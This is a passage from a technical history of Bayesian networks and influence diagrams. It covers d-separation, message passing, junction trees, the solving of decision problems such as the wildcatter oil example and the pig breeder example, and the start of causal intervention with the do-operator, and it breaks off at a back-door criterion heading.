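D-separation is sound, but if the graph is wrong, the independences derived from it may not hold in reality. Applied to Friedman's bidding model, for example, d-separation correctly gives the independence assumption that lost the oil companies money.

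Geiger and Pearl proved the converse, known as completeness. If $Z$ does not d-separate $X$ and $Y$, then $X$ and $Y$ are dependent given $Z$ in at least one distribution that factorises along the DAG. A rule that uses only the arrows therefore cannot find more independences than d-separation does without being wrong for some distributions.

Even though d-separation is complete, variables that are not d-separated can be independent in a particular distribution. Shachter gives the example of a contest in which the player spins two coins, with an arrow from each spin to the prize. If both coins are fair and the player wins when they match, then seeing one coin land heads leaves the chance of winning at one half. Each pair of variables is independent, although any two of them determine the third. No DAG can represent both facts. Nodes with an arrow between them are never d-separated, so the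 DAG in the example shows only that the two spins are independent of each other. A DAG with fewer arrows would falsely imply that at least one variable is independent of the other two together.

This coincidence disappears if the coins are even slightly biased. In *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* (1995), Meek proved that if one draws the entries of the tables at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of an independence that d-separation misses is zero. This is less reassuring for models that people build by hand, because they tend to choose fair coins and strict rules, which a random draw would never produce. Meek also points out that when people try to recover a graph from data, a very weak dependence can look like independence in a finite sample.

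### Graphs that differ only in their arrows

Two DAGs are Markov equivalent if they represent exactly the same conditional independences. The three-node patterns are the simplest case. In *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (1990), Verma and Pearl compare the chain $A \to B \to C$, the reversed chain $A \leftarrow B \leftarrow C$ and the fork $A \leftarrow B \to C$. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(a)\,P(b \mid a)\,P(c \mid b) = P(c)\,P(b \mid c)\,P(a \mid b) = P(b)\,P(a \mid b)\,P(c \mid b),$$

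so the tables for any of these graphs determine the tables for the other two. All three represent one independence, that of $A$ and $C$ given $B$. The common effect $A \to B \leftarrow C$ has the factorisation $P(a)\,P(c)\,P(b \mid a, c)$ instead, and makes $A$ and $C$ independent when $B$ is unknown.

Verma and Pearl show that two DAGs are equivalent if and only if they have the same skeleton (the lines without their arrowheads) and the same unmarried parents (pairs of nodes with arrows into the same child but no line between them).

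The sneezing network has one pair of unmarried parents, Cold and Cat allergy, so its arrows into Sneezing point the same way in every equivalent graph. Reversing the arrow from Cold to Sneezing would create the chain Cat allergy → Sneezing → Cold, and the graph would no longer imply that Cat allergy and Cold are independent.

Either of the other two arrows, from Cat to Cat allergy or from Cat to Scratched furniture, can be reversed, but not both, because Cat allergy and Scratched furniture would then be unmarried parents of Cat. If the arrow runs from Cat allergy to Cat, the new tables give an allergic attack a probability of 0.1, and a cat a probability of 1 if there is an attack and 1/9 if there is not. Every joint state has the same probability as before, and the network needs just as many numbers. No amount of data on these five variables could favour one version over the other, although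 nobody thinks an allergic attack causes a cat to be in the house.

The direction of a single arrow in a Bayesian network may mean nothing. The skeleton (which variables are joined, ignoring direction) and the unmarried parents (variables that point to the same child but are not joined to each other) together determine which independences the graph implies. They fix the direction of the two arrows from unmarried parents to their child, but reading even those arrows as causes takes further assumptions.

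### Independences that hold only sometimes

Two variables can be independent given one value of a third variable but dependent given another. The arrows of a DAG cannot show this kind of independence. Conditional independence must hold for every value of the third variable.

In the example with the simpler numbers, a visitor who is not sneezing has neither a cold nor an attack, so the two are independent given no sneeze. They are dependent given a sneeze. Since the graph has to allow for both cases, Sneezing does not d-separate them. A cold makes no difference to whether she sneezes during an attack, but it determines whether she sneezes when there is no attack, so the graph must keep the arrow from Cold to Sneezing. A reader can find these facts in the network only by noticing which entries in its tables are equal.

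Pearl shows how wasteful this can be with the example of a detector that goes off if any of several coins lands heads. With ten coins, the detector's table has $2^{10} = 1024$ entries, all but one equal to 1, although one sentence can state the rule. If the detector comes first in the order and the coins after it, the graph needs an arrow between every pair of nodes, 55 in all. When the detector has gone off, each coin's probability depends on whether all the earlier coins were tails. Once one earlier coin is known to be heads, the other earlier coins no longer matter, but the arrows cannot show this.

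Experts often use a standard pattern instead of filling in a large table. In a "noisy OR", each cause is likely to trigger the effect on its own, and one number per cause is enough. The sneezing table in the original network fits this pattern. The probability of sneezing is 0.9 with either cause alone and 0.99 with both, because the visitor then avoids sneezing only if both causes fail, which has probability $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$.

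When a network has deterministic nodes, an extended rule can find some independencies that d-separation misses. Suppose a sneeze may wake a dog and may lead the friend to offer a tissue. If we know whether the visitor has a cold and whether she has an attack, we also know whether she sneezes, so the dog and the tissue are independent. d-separation misses this because nobody observed the sneeze itself. The extended rule, which Verma and Pearl describe, also treats a path as blocked if the known variables determine a node on it.

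### Passing messages along the arrows

Independence also reduces the computation. Pearl's 1982 method works on trees in which every node except the first has exactly one parent. Each node exchanges messages only with its parent and children, and combines the messages it receives to compute the probability of each of its values.

If two nodes simply sent each other their current probabilities, they could count the same evidence repeatedly. Scratches make a cat more likely, and a cat makes scratches more likely, so both probabilities could keep rising for ever. In Pearl's solution, each node stores the evidence from above and the evidence from below separately, and leaves out of each message whatever originally came from its recipient. The effect of new evidence then spreads through the tree once and stops. If all the nodes work at the same time, this takes time proportional to the longest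 path. Geneticists had developed very similar schemes for family trees by 1978, but no one made the connection for about a decade.

In the sneezing network, Sneezing has two parents. Kim and Pearl, in *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems* (1983), extended the method to effects with several causes. It then works whenever at most one path joins any two nodes. With a sneeze and scratches as evidence, and with the simpler numbers, the messages that lead to Cold are as follows:

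1. Scratched furniture sends Cat the probability of scratches with a cat and without one, 0.8 and 0.1.
2. Cat multiplies these by 0.2 and 0.8, which gives 0.16 and 0.08. Rescaled to sum to 1, they are 2/3 and 1/3, and Cat passes them to Cat allergy.
3. Cat allergy computes the probability of an attack, $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.5 = \tfrac{1}{3}$, and sends it to Sneezing.
4. Sneezing sends Cold the probability of a sneeze with a cold and without one, 1 and 1/3.
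5. Cold multiplies these by 0.1 and 0.9, which gives 0.1 and 0.3. Rescaled, the probability of a cold is 0.25.

This agrees with the earlier result, and no step involved more than three variables.

### Junction trees

The method fails if there are two paths between the same nodes. Suppose people with cats leave a window open in winter, so that Cat also has an arrow into Cold. Evidence about the cat now reaches Sneezing by two routes, and the two messages are no longer independent.

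Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter (1988), in *Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures*, dealt with such loops by grouping variables into clusters that form a tree. Lauritzen (2003), in *Local computation in junction trees*, sets out the steps:

1. Form the moral graph of the whole network.
2. Add lines until every loop of four or more nodes has a shortcut across it. This is called triangulation.
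3. Find the cliques, the largest groups in which every node has a line to every other. Arrange them in a tree, the junction tree, so that any variable that two cliques share is also in every clique between them.
4. Give each clique a table over its variables. Multiply each of the network's tables into one clique that contains both the variable and its parents.
5. Set to zero every entry that conflicts with the evidence. Then send messages from the ends of the tree to one chosen clique, and from there back to the ends. Before sending a message, a clique sums over the variables that the recipient doesn't have.

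At the end, each clique's table holds the joint probability of its variables and the evidence.

With the open window, the cliques are, in order, {Cat, Scratched furniture}, {Cat, Cold, Cat allergy} and {Cold, Cat allergy, Sneezing}. Suppose a cold has probability 0.3 if there is a cat and 0.05 if there is not, which keeps the overall probability at 0.1. After a sneeze and the sight of scratches, the entries of the middle clique that include a cold sum to 0.052 and all its entries sum to 0.108, so the probability of a cold is 0.48. It was 0.59 before she saw the scratches. The scratches still help to explain the sneeze away, but because they suggest a cat, they now also suggest an open window, so the probability of a cold falls much less than it did without the open window.

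Spiegelhalter and colleagues applied the method to newborns with suspected heart disease, whom other hospitals referred by telephone to Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. Their demonstration network has 20 variables and needs 230 numbers. A report that the baby's electrocardiogram shows an enlarged left ventricle raises the probability of one of the six diseases in the network from 22 to 64 percent. The computation also updates the probabilities of every other variable, including the results of tests that nobody has done yet.

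### Small networks that are hard to solve

A compact network does not guarantee fast answers. Cooper (1990), in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*, proved that exact inference is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. These problems include many scheduling problems and logic puzzles for which nobody knows a method that is always fast.

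One can see why by turning a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has $n$ statements that may be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "$A$ is true, or $B$ is false, or $C$ is true". Each statement becomes a node with probability 1/2. Each condition becomes a deterministic node with three parents, and a chain of further nodes, each with two parents, checks whether all the conditions hold. Every table is tiny. The probability that the last node is "yes" is

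$$\frac{\text{number of solutions}}{2^n},$$

so even finding out whether it is above zero amounts to finding out whether the puzzle has a solution.

In a junction tree, the difficulty appears as large cliques. A clique of $k$ yes-or-no variables needs a table with $2^k$ entries, so if one clique contains most of the network, the tree saves little over the full joint distribution. Clique size depends on which lines one adds in the triangulation. Finding the best choice is a hard problem, though Lauritzen notes that good practical algorithms exist.

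Cooper's result concerns the worst case. Inference remains easy in networks without loops as long as no node has too many parents, and in many networks with loops if their cliques stay small. For the rest, one can approximate the answer by simulating many random cases.

### Why Bayesian networks overtook influence diagrams

Influence diagrams came first and could also represent decisions, yet researchers in artificial intelligence mostly took up Bayesian networks. In a 2005 retrospective titled *Influence Diagrams*, Pearl attributed this to four features that make graphical models useful: probabilities stored in separate modules, systematic methods of construction, an explicit encoding of independences, and efficient inference. In his account, these features defined Bayesian networks from the start, but the original influence diagrams lacked a formal basis for them and so had only a mild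 influence on research into automated reasoning.

Boutilier is more favourable in *The Influence of Influence Diagrams on Artificial Intelligence* (2005). He thinks Howard and Matheson's article had a substantial impact, both through its model of decisions under uncertainty and in less direct ways.

Pearl's criticism fits the diagrams of 1981 better than those of the late 1980s. Smith (1989), in *Influence Diagrams for Statistical Modelling*, made Howard and Matheson's results rigorous, generalised them, and showed how to read new independences from an influence diagram. His proofs use only three properties of conditional independence, so, like those of Verma and Pearl, they also apply outside probability. The researchers were also in contact, and Verma and Pearl thank Smith for checking their proof of soundness. They also point out that d-separation gives a rigorous basis for reversing arrows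 and removing nodes, steps that analysts were by then using to solve influence diagrams directly.

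## Solving an influence diagram, 1986–2001

Solving an influence diagram means finding the choices with the highest expected utility. *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams* (Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, 2011) credits Scott Olmsted with a method that does this by reversing arrows, without a decision tree. It credits Shachter with the first published algorithm, in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986). Shachter's algorithm removes nodes one at a time until only a single utility node is left. That node holds the expected utility of the best plan, and the choices recorded along the way make up the plan.

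### Policies and strategies

The usual example comes from Howard Raiffa's 1968 textbook on decision analysis, and *A Computational Theory of Decision Networks* (Zhang, 1994) gives its figures. A wildcatter, someone who drills for oil outside known oilfields, must decide whether to drill at a site. The hole may be dry, wet or soaking. She can first pay for a seismic test, which reports no structure, an open structure or a closed one in the rock. The test costs 10, with all amounts in thousands of dollars.

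| | Dry | Wet | Soaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Payoff from drilling | −70 | 50 | 200 |
| Chance that a test reports no structure | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Chance that a test reports an open structure | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance that a test reports a closed structure | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The diagram has two decision nodes, Test and Drill, and two chance nodes, Oil and Report. Oil and Test have arrows into Report, which takes the extra value "no result" if she orders no test. Information arcs run from Test and Report to Drill. Total utility is the sum of the values of two utility nodes: Test cost, whose parent is Test, and Drilling payoff, whose parents are Oil and Drill.

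A policy for a decision assigns a choice to every combination of values that the decision's parents can take. A strategy consists of one policy for each decision. Drill's parents have $2 \times 4 = 8$ combinations of values, so there are $2^8 = 256$ policies for Drill and, with two choices for Test, 512 strategies. Most of these differ only in what the wildcatter would do in impossible situations, such as reading a report of a closed structure when she ordered no test. Ignoring these differences leaves ten distinct plans, two without the test and eight with it.

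Nilsson and Lauritzen, in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (2000), write a policy as a table $\delta_d(x_d \mid x_{\text{pa}(d)})$, where $\text{pa}(d)$ stands for the parents of $d$. For a policy that doesn't randomise, the entry is 1 for the choice it prescribes and 0 for the others. Fixing a strategy $q$ therefore turns every decision node into a chance node, and the influence diagram into a Bayesian network with the joint distribution

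$$f_q(x) = \prod_{r \text{ chance}} P(x_r \mid x_{\text{pa}(r)}) \prod_{d \text{ decision}} \delta_d(x_d \mid x_{\text{pa}(d)}).$$

The expected utility of the strategy is

$$EU(q) = \sum_x f_q(x)\,U(x),$$

where $U$ is the sum of the utility nodes.

One could compute this number for every strategy and keep the best strategy, as the program GeNIe does by default, according to Terho, Oliveira and colleagues (2026). This is easy with ten strategies, but a single yes-or-no decision that follows ten yes-or-no observations has $2^{1024}$ strategies, a number with 309 digits.

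### Removing nodes

Shachter's method finds the best strategy without listing them all. It uses four operations on the graph, which Shachter later restated as follows:

- Delete any decision node or unobserved chance node that has no children. Such a "barren" node can't affect the utility.
- If the only child of a chance node $X$ is a utility node, average $X$ out. The utility $u(x, y)$ becomes $\sum_x P(x \mid y)\,u(x, y)$, and the utility node takes over any parents of $X$ that it didn't already have.
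- If the only child of a decision node $D$ is a utility node, and the decision maker will know all of that node's other parents $k$ when she decides, maximise over $D$. The utility $u(d, k)$ becomes $\max_d u(d, k)$. The best choice of $d$ for each $k$ is the policy.
- If a chance node can't be averaged out because it has an arrow into another chance node, reverse that arrow with Bayes' rule. Each of the two nodes then inherits the other's parents.

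Reversing an arrow from $X$ to $Y$ must not create a loop. If a second route along the arrows leads from $X$ to $Y$, one has to deal with the nodes on that route first. In a diagram with several utility nodes, one can also merge two of them by adding their values. These operations are always enough to solve the diagram if it has no loops, its decisions have a fixed order and the decision maker forgets nothing.

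### The oil problem, step by step

Oil has to be removed before Drill, the last decision, because the payoff depends on Oil, which the wildcatter won't know when she decides.

1. Reverse the arrow from Oil to Report. The probability of a dry hole together with a report of no structure is $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.30$, and the other entries below come about in the same way. Dividing a row by its sum gives the probabilities of the oil given the report.

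| Report | Dry | Wet | Soaking | Sum | Expected payoff from drilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No structure | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.41 | −30.5 |
| Open structure | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 32.9 |
| Closed structure | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 87.5 |

2. Average out Oil, which gives the last column. After an open structure, for instance, drilling is worth $(0.15 \times (-70) + 0.12 \times 50 + 0.08 \times 200)/0.35 \approx 32.9$. Without a test, it is worth $0.5 \times (-70) + 0.3 \times 50 + 0.2 \times 200 = 20$.
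3. Maximise over Drill. The wildcatter should drill unless the report is "no structure", in which case she does better to walk away with 0.
4. Average out Report. With a test, this gives $0.41 \times 0 + 0.35 \times 32.9 + 0.24 \times 87.5 = 32.5$. Without one, it remains 20.
5. Add the test cost, and maximise over Test. Testing is worth $32.5 - 10 = 22.5$ and not testing 20, so she should order the test.

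The best strategy can still lose money. She has a 0.41 chance of paying for the test and then giving up the site, and a 0.20 chance of drilling a dry hole and losing 80. The expected value is positive because she also has a 0.18 chance of gaining 190.

### Why the order matters

Written as one formula, the calculation is

$$\max_t \Big[ -c(t) + \sum_r \max_d \sum_o P(o)\,P(r \mid o, t)\,u(o, d) \Big],$$

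where $c$ is the test cost, and $t$, $r$, $d$ and $o$ are the values of Test, Report, Drill and Oil. The order of the sums and maxima follows the order in which the wildcatter learns things. The sum over reports stands to the left of the maximum over drilling because she has the report when she decides, and the sum over oil stands to its right because she doesn't know the oil.

Swapping a sum with a maximum can change the result, though swapping two sums or two maxima does not. If the test is free, the correct value is 32.5. Maximising over drilling after summing over the reports gives 20, the value for someone who ignores the report. Maximising before summing over the oil gives $0.3 \times 50 + 0.2 \times 200 = 55$, the value for someone who knows what is in the ground.

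The restriction increases the computation required. In a Bayesian network, one can sum out the variables in whatever order keeps the tables small. In an influence diagram, some variables must be removed before others, which can make the tables larger. Later methods loosened the restriction. Hansen, Shi and Khaled, in *A POMDP Approach to Influence Diagram Evaluation*, for example, allow a more flexible order of removal using a technique from planning problems in which the true state is hidden.

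### What information is worth

*Myopic Value of Information in Influence Diagrams* (Dittmer and Jensen, 1997) describes the value of information as the difference in expected value between two models that differ only in the sequence of observations and decisions. The oil site is worth 20 without any information and 32.5 with a free test report, so the report is worth 12.5. With an information arc from Oil to Drill, the site is worth 55, so perfect information is worth 35.

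The test's whole value of 12.5 comes from one of its three possible results, "no structure". The wildcatter would drill without the test, and she still drills if it reports an open or closed structure. If it reports no structure, she doesn't drill and avoids an expected loss of 30.5. This result has probability 0.41, and multiplying the two numbers gives about 12.5. A cruder test that couldn't tell open from closed structures would be worth as much to her, although it would provide less information about the oil.

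The value of perfect information also depends on what other information is available. A wildcatter who can buy the test for 10 can already expect 22.5, so perfect information adds only $55 - 22.5 = 32.5$.

That information can't have negative value for a single decision maker follows from the order of the sum and the maximum. For any function $g$ of a choice $d$ and an observation $r$,

$$\max_d \sum_r g(d, r) \;\le\; \sum_r \max_d g(d, r).$$

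On the left she makes one choice for all observations, and on the right she makes the best choice for each, which may be the same every time. The argument holds only if nothing else in the model changes when she gets the information. A landowner who learns that she has seen a promising report may raise the price of the lease, and she may be worse off than without the report.

The wildcatter can't put a value on learning her drilling payoff in advance, just as the agency couldn't for the exposure. The payoff depends on whether she drills, so an information arc from the payoff to that decision would create a cycle.

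One can sometimes tell from the arrows alone that information is worthless. Nilsson and Lauritzen call a parent of a decision non-requisite if the decision and its other parents d-separate it from every utility node that the decision can affect. If the wildcatter already knew how much oil there was, the report would be non-requisite, and one could delete its arc into Drill without losing anything. It is harder to tell from the graph that information can be valuable, because a requisite parent might still be useless whatever the probabilities and utilities. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) gave the first complete graphical criterion for this in diagrams with several decisions.

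### Utilities that add up

Influence diagrams originally had exactly one utility node (Luque and Díez, 2010, *Variable elimination for influence diagrams with super value nodes*). Tatman and Shachter (1990) introduced the "super value node" in *Dynamic programming and influence diagrams*. This node combines the values of several utility nodes, usually by adding them.

Suppose a machine is either working or broken each month, and its owner decides each month whether to service it. A single utility node covering a year would have 24 parents and a table with $2^{24}$ entries, or about 17 million. If the year's utility is the sum of separate monthly profits, twelve tables with four entries each are enough. The problem can then be solved by dynamic programming, working backwards one month at a time. Shachter advises merging utility nodes as late as possible, so that each removal involves only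 a small table.

Separate utility nodes can also show that a decision doesn't depend on some of the past. Zhang extends the oil problem with a third decision, how to sell the oil, which the wildcatter makes after learning how much the well produced and what the market is like. With separate nodes for the revenue and the costs of testing, drilling and selling, d-separation shows that the test, its result and the decision to drill are irrelevant to the sale once she knows how much oil there is, so the costs of testing and drilling are sunk. A graph with a single utility node can't show this, because it has to allow for utilities in which the fee for the test changes which way of selling is best.

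Such utilities are plausible. Suppose the wildcatter has 75 in the bank. She can survive a dry hole that costs 70, but the test fee and a dry hole together would bankrupt her. Her utilities are then not additive, even though the costs are, because the harm the fee does depends on what she finds. Drawing two utility nodes therefore assumes that her preferences are additive, which is reasonable if the sums are small compared with her wealth.

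### Decision makers who forget

Shachter's method relies on the no-forgetting rule, which becomes impractical in long problems. Zhang cites a model of acute abdominal pain in which six observations precede each treatment decision. By the tenth decision, a doctor who forgets nothing must consider 60 observations and nine earlier decisions. If each has two possible values, the policy needs a table with $2^{69}$ entries. If the doctor uses only the current and previous periods, the table needs $2^{13} = 8192$ entries. Jensen and Nielsen (2012), in *Probabilistic Decision Graphs for Optimization under Uncertainty*, likewise turn to approximations because solution methods scale badly with the length of the decision sequence.

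The no-forgetting rule, which assumes that whoever makes a decision knows all earlier decisions and observations, can be false. Several people may share a goal and divide the decisions among themselves without being able to tell each other everything they know. Lauritzen and Nilsson therefore dropped the rule in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (2001). In their limited-memory influence diagrams (LIMIDs), the decision maker knows only the values of a decision node's parents when deciding, so anything she remembers from earlier needs its own arc into that node.

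Their example is a pig breeder who sells a pig after four months, for 1,000 Danish kroner if it is healthy and 300 if it has a certain disease. The pig is ill in the first month with probability 0.1. From one month to the next, a healthy pig falls ill with probability 0.2, and an ill one stays ill with probability 0.9. An injection costs 100 kroner and lowers these probabilities to 0.1 and 0.5. In each of the first three months a vet tests the pig and may inject it. The test is positive for 80 percent of ill pigs and 10 percent of healthy ones. The breeder keeps no records, so each decision has only the latest test result as its parent.

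Lauritzen and Nilsson solve the problem by single policy updating. They start with any strategy, hold all its policies but one fixed, and replace that one with the policy that does best alongside the others. They then do the same for the next decision, and stop when a full round brings no improvement. If the vet at first injects at random, the pig is worth 644 kroner on average, after the cost of injections. Changing the third decision to "inject if the test is positive" raises this to 667, and the same change to the second decision raises it to 690. Changing the first decision to "never inject" then raises it to 727, and another round changes nothing.

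| Strategy | Expected value in kroner |
|---|---|
| Always inject | 586 |
| Inject at random | 644 |
| Never inject | 669 |
| Inject after every positive test | 718 |
| Best strategy without records | 727 |
| Best strategy with full records | 729 |

Keeping records is worth 2 kroner per pig. With records, the breeder would have the vet inject a pig in the second month only if its first two tests were both positive, and in the third month if either the third test or both of the first two were positive.

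### Local and global optima

Each step of single policy updating raises the expected utility or leaves it the same, so the method always ends at a strategy that no change to a single policy can improve, though this may not be the best strategy. *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2011) describes a game in which players in separate rooms each add a ball to an urn or remove one. The urn holds at most two balls, and the players win together if it is empty at the end. With two players and a full urn, they win if both remove a ball. But if the method starts with both adding a ball, changing only one player's move still leaves a ball in the urn, so the method can stop there with no chance of winning. If it starts from random moves, it finds the winning strategy.

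For some diagrams, Lauritzen and Nilsson can guarantee the best strategy. They look for a decision which, together with its parents, d-separates the utilities it can affect from all other decisions and their parents. Such a decision has a policy that is best whatever happens at the others. Having found that policy, one turns the decision into a chance node and looks for the next such decision. If this succeeds for every decision, the diagram is "soluble", and a single round of updating in that order finds the best strategy, provided it starts from random choices. (Under a strategy without randomness, some situations may have probability zero, and then the method can't tell good choices in them from bad ones.)

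Every ordinary influence diagram is soluble once all the arcs implied by the no-forgetting assumption are drawn, because the last decision then has every earlier decision and observation among its parents. The method is useful for these diagrams too. Nilsson and Lauritzen first delete the arcs from non-requisite parents, and then need not follow the usual order of removal within the junction tree. In their example with four decisions, the largest clique has four variables, compared with six under an older method. If every variable has two values, the clique's table has 16 entries instead of 64.

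The diagram of the forgetful pig breeder isn't soluble, but one can still find out how far from the best its solution could be. Lauritzen and Nilsson add arcs that tell the breeder, at each decision, the true health of the pig in the previous month, along with the previous test and treatment. The new diagram is soluble and its best strategy is worth 732 kroner. Since extra information can't hurt, no strategy for the original diagram is worth more than 732, so 727 is at most 5 kroner short. (The problem is small enough to check all 64 strategies, and 727 is in fact the best.)

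In general, the best strategy for a LIMID is very hard to find. Mauá and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete even if at most one path joins any two nodes and no variable has more than three values. Inference in a Bayesian network of this kind is fast, and so is computing the expected utility of any given strategy. The problem is hard because there are so many strategies and one can't settle the decisions one at a time. Mauá and colleagues' exact algorithm discards a partial strategy if another is at least as good whatever the remaining policies are. It solved randomly generated problems with up to 150 variables and $10^{64}$ strategies. They also showed that an algorithm can efficiently find a strategy as close to the optimum as desired if the cliques are small and the number of values per variable is limited.

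The program Hugin uses single policy updating by default, and Terho and colleagues warn that it may miss the best strategy in some diagrams with limited memory. Most recent methods instead translate the diagram into a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem that fast general-purpose software can solve. The linear program has a variable for each choice in each situation the decision maker could be in, equal to 1 if she makes that choice there and 0 if she doesn't. It can also maximise measures other than expected utility, such as the average over the worst 5 percent of outcomes. Terho and colleagues find that earlier translations work well for problems that repeat the same pattern over time, like the pig breeder's, but slow down when variables have many values. Their own translation solves problems with many-valued variables much faster.

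### Choosing without a causal story

None of these methods asks what an arrow between two chance nodes means. If $o$ now stands for an outcome, meaning everything the utility depends on, then the expected utility of a strategy $q$ is

$$EU(q) = \sum_o P(o \mid q)\,u(o).$$

Two diagrams that give every strategy the same distribution of outcomes therefore lead to the same choices. This is why reversing the arrow between Carcinogenicity and Test left the agency's best policy unchanged. The arrow from Oil to Report arguably runs against the geology, since a closed structure, such as a dome in the rock, traps oil and so helps determine where it collects, but this doesn't change the best choices either.

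The arrows that lead out of the wildcatter's decisions are different, like the agency's arrow from Usage to Exposure. Shachter calls the wildcatter's control over a decision "a causal notion", because the wildcatter believes her choice will have some effect on the world. Lauritzen and Nilsson point out that when a variable's parents include decisions, its table is in general a family of distributions, one for each act. It becomes a true conditional distribution only once a strategy is in place. The wildcatter needs to know what will happen if she drills, which may differ from what usually happens where people drill.

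Suppose many wildcatters follow the best strategy at sites like hers and publish their results. They drill only after a report of an open or closed structure, so a third of their holes are dry instead of half, and their average payoff from drilling is 55.1. A newcomer who drilled without a test would average 20, not the published 55.1. The published average is calculated correctly, but it applies only to sites that the other wildcatters selected by testing.

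Which arrows must be read causally therefore depends on what she can do. Suppose a surveyor offers to fake a report of a closed structure, and she adds this option to the diagram as a decision with an arrow into Report. If the arrow between the chance nodes runs from Oil to Report, faking the report doesn't change the probability of oil. If she has reversed that arrow and leaves the table for Oil unchanged, faking the report raises the probability of a soaking hole in the diagram from 0.20 to 0.42. Both diagrams give the same answers about whether to test and when to drill, but only the first gives the right answer about the fake report.

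## From independence to intervention, 1990–1995

The wildcatter who is thinking of faking a report has two graphs that give the same probabilities but different effects for her action. In the early 1990s, two groups of researchers worked out what assumptions are needed to predict the effects of actions from a graph. The philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines set out their account in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993). Pearl's *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (1995) showed statisticians how to derive a formula for a treatment's effect from a diagram of the assumed causes. In both accounts, an arrow means that the parent causes the child directly, with no other variable in the graph between them.

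### Deleting a table

In this invented example, a hospital has a drug for an illness, and its doctors give the drug mostly to the severely ill.

| Severity | Share of patients | Chance of getting the drug | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Mild | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Severity has arrows into Treatment and Recovery, and Treatment has an arrow into Recovery. The drug raises the chance of recovery from 0.4 to 0.5 for severe cases and from 0.8 to 0.9 for mild ones. Of the patients who get the drug, 80 percent have severe cases, so their recovery rate is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.58$. Of those who don't get it, 20 percent have severe cases, so their recovery rate is $0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. The patients who take the drug recover less often, even though it helps both groups, because severity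 is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and recovery.

To find out what would happen if everyone got the drug, one needs a different probability. Let $do(t)$ stand for an intervention that sets Treatment to $t$ whatever the patient's severity. Then $P(r \mid t)$ is the recovery rate among patients whose doctors chose treatment $t$, and $P(r \mid do(t))$ is the rate if the hospital gave treatment $t$ to everyone. (In 1995 Pearl wrote "set" instead of "do".)

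A causal Bayesian network is a Bayesian network with one further assumption: if someone sets a variable by intervention, that variable's table no longer applies, and all the other tables stay as they were. Before the intervention, the joint distribution is

$$P(s, t, r) = P(s)\,P(t \mid s)\,P(r \mid s, t).$$

The middle factor describes the doctors' habits, which the intervention overrides. Severe cases are as common as before and the drug works as before, so the other two factors remain:

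$$P(s, r \mid do(t)) = P(s)\,P(r \mid s, t).$$

Summing over severity gives a recovery rate of $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.70$ if everyone gets the drug, and 0.60 if nobody does. For any number of variables,

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid do(x_i)) = \prod_{j \neq i} P(x_j \mid x_{\text{pa}(j)})$$

for every joint state in which $X_i$ has the value it was set to, and 0 for all others. This is the truncated factorisation. Cox and Wermuth (2004), in *Causality*, describe the difference in terms of the confounder. Conditioning on treatment weights severity by $P(s \mid t)$, while intervening weights it by $P(s)$, because giving people a drug does not change how ill they were beforehand.

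We can also compute this number directly from the hospital's records, because deleting the factor $P(t \mid s)$ amounts to dividing by it. Among 1,000 patients, 400 severe ones get the drug and 200 of them recover, while 100 mild ones get it and 90 recover. Each severe patient had a 0.8 chance of getting the drug and so counts as $1/0.8 = 1.25$ patients. Each mild one had a 0.2 chance and counts as $1/0.2 = 5$. The total is $250 + 450 = 700$ recoveries per 1,000 patients.

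The assumption that the other tables stay the same can be false. If treating everyone leaves the nurses too little time for each patient, the table for Recovery also changes, so the action is not an intervention on Treatment alone.

Several people arrived at this formula. Pearl traces the idea of wiping out part of a model to the econometricians Strotz and Wold in 1960, and notes that the epidemiologist James Robins had an equivalent formula in 1986. Spirtes and colleagues proved the formula as their "Manipulation Theorem", and reported that the statistician Stephen Fienberg had conjectured it at a 1991 seminar.

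### Equations with disturbances

Pearl derived the truncated factorisation from a more detailed kind of model. In a structural causal model, each variable is a fixed function of its parents and a disturbance:

$$X_i = f_i(X_{\text{pa}(i)}, \varepsilon_i).$$

The disturbance $\varepsilon_i$ stands for everything else that affects $X_i$. In the basic version the disturbances are independent of each other, and a factor that affects two or more variables must be its own variable in the graph, even if nobody can measure it.

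For Recovery, let $\varepsilon$ be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and let the patient recover if $\varepsilon$ is below the matching entry in the hospital's table. A severe patient who gets the drug then recovers if $\varepsilon < 0.5$, which happens with probability 0.5. An intervention on Treatment removes the equation for Treatment and substitutes the chosen value into the other equations. The remaining functions and disturbances don't change, so the remaining tables don't change either, which gives the truncated factorisation.

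The equations also determine things that the tables do not, such as how many patients the drug harms. In the model just described, any mild patient who would recover without the drug would also recover with it, so the drug saves 10 percent of mild patients and harms none. Under a different function, 70 percent of mild patients could recover either way, 20 percent only with the drug and 10 percent only without it, so the drug would harm one mild patient in ten. The recovery rates would still be 0.9 with the drug and 0.8 without it, so no trial that gives each patient either the drug or nothing could distinguish the two models.

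In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) describe three kinds of question as seeing, doing and imagining. An ordinary Bayesian network can answer the first kind, such as how often treated patients recover. A causal Bayesian network can also answer the second, such as how many would recover if everyone got the drug. The third kind is counterfactual, such as whether a particular patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it, and answering it requires the functions.

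### The back-door criterion

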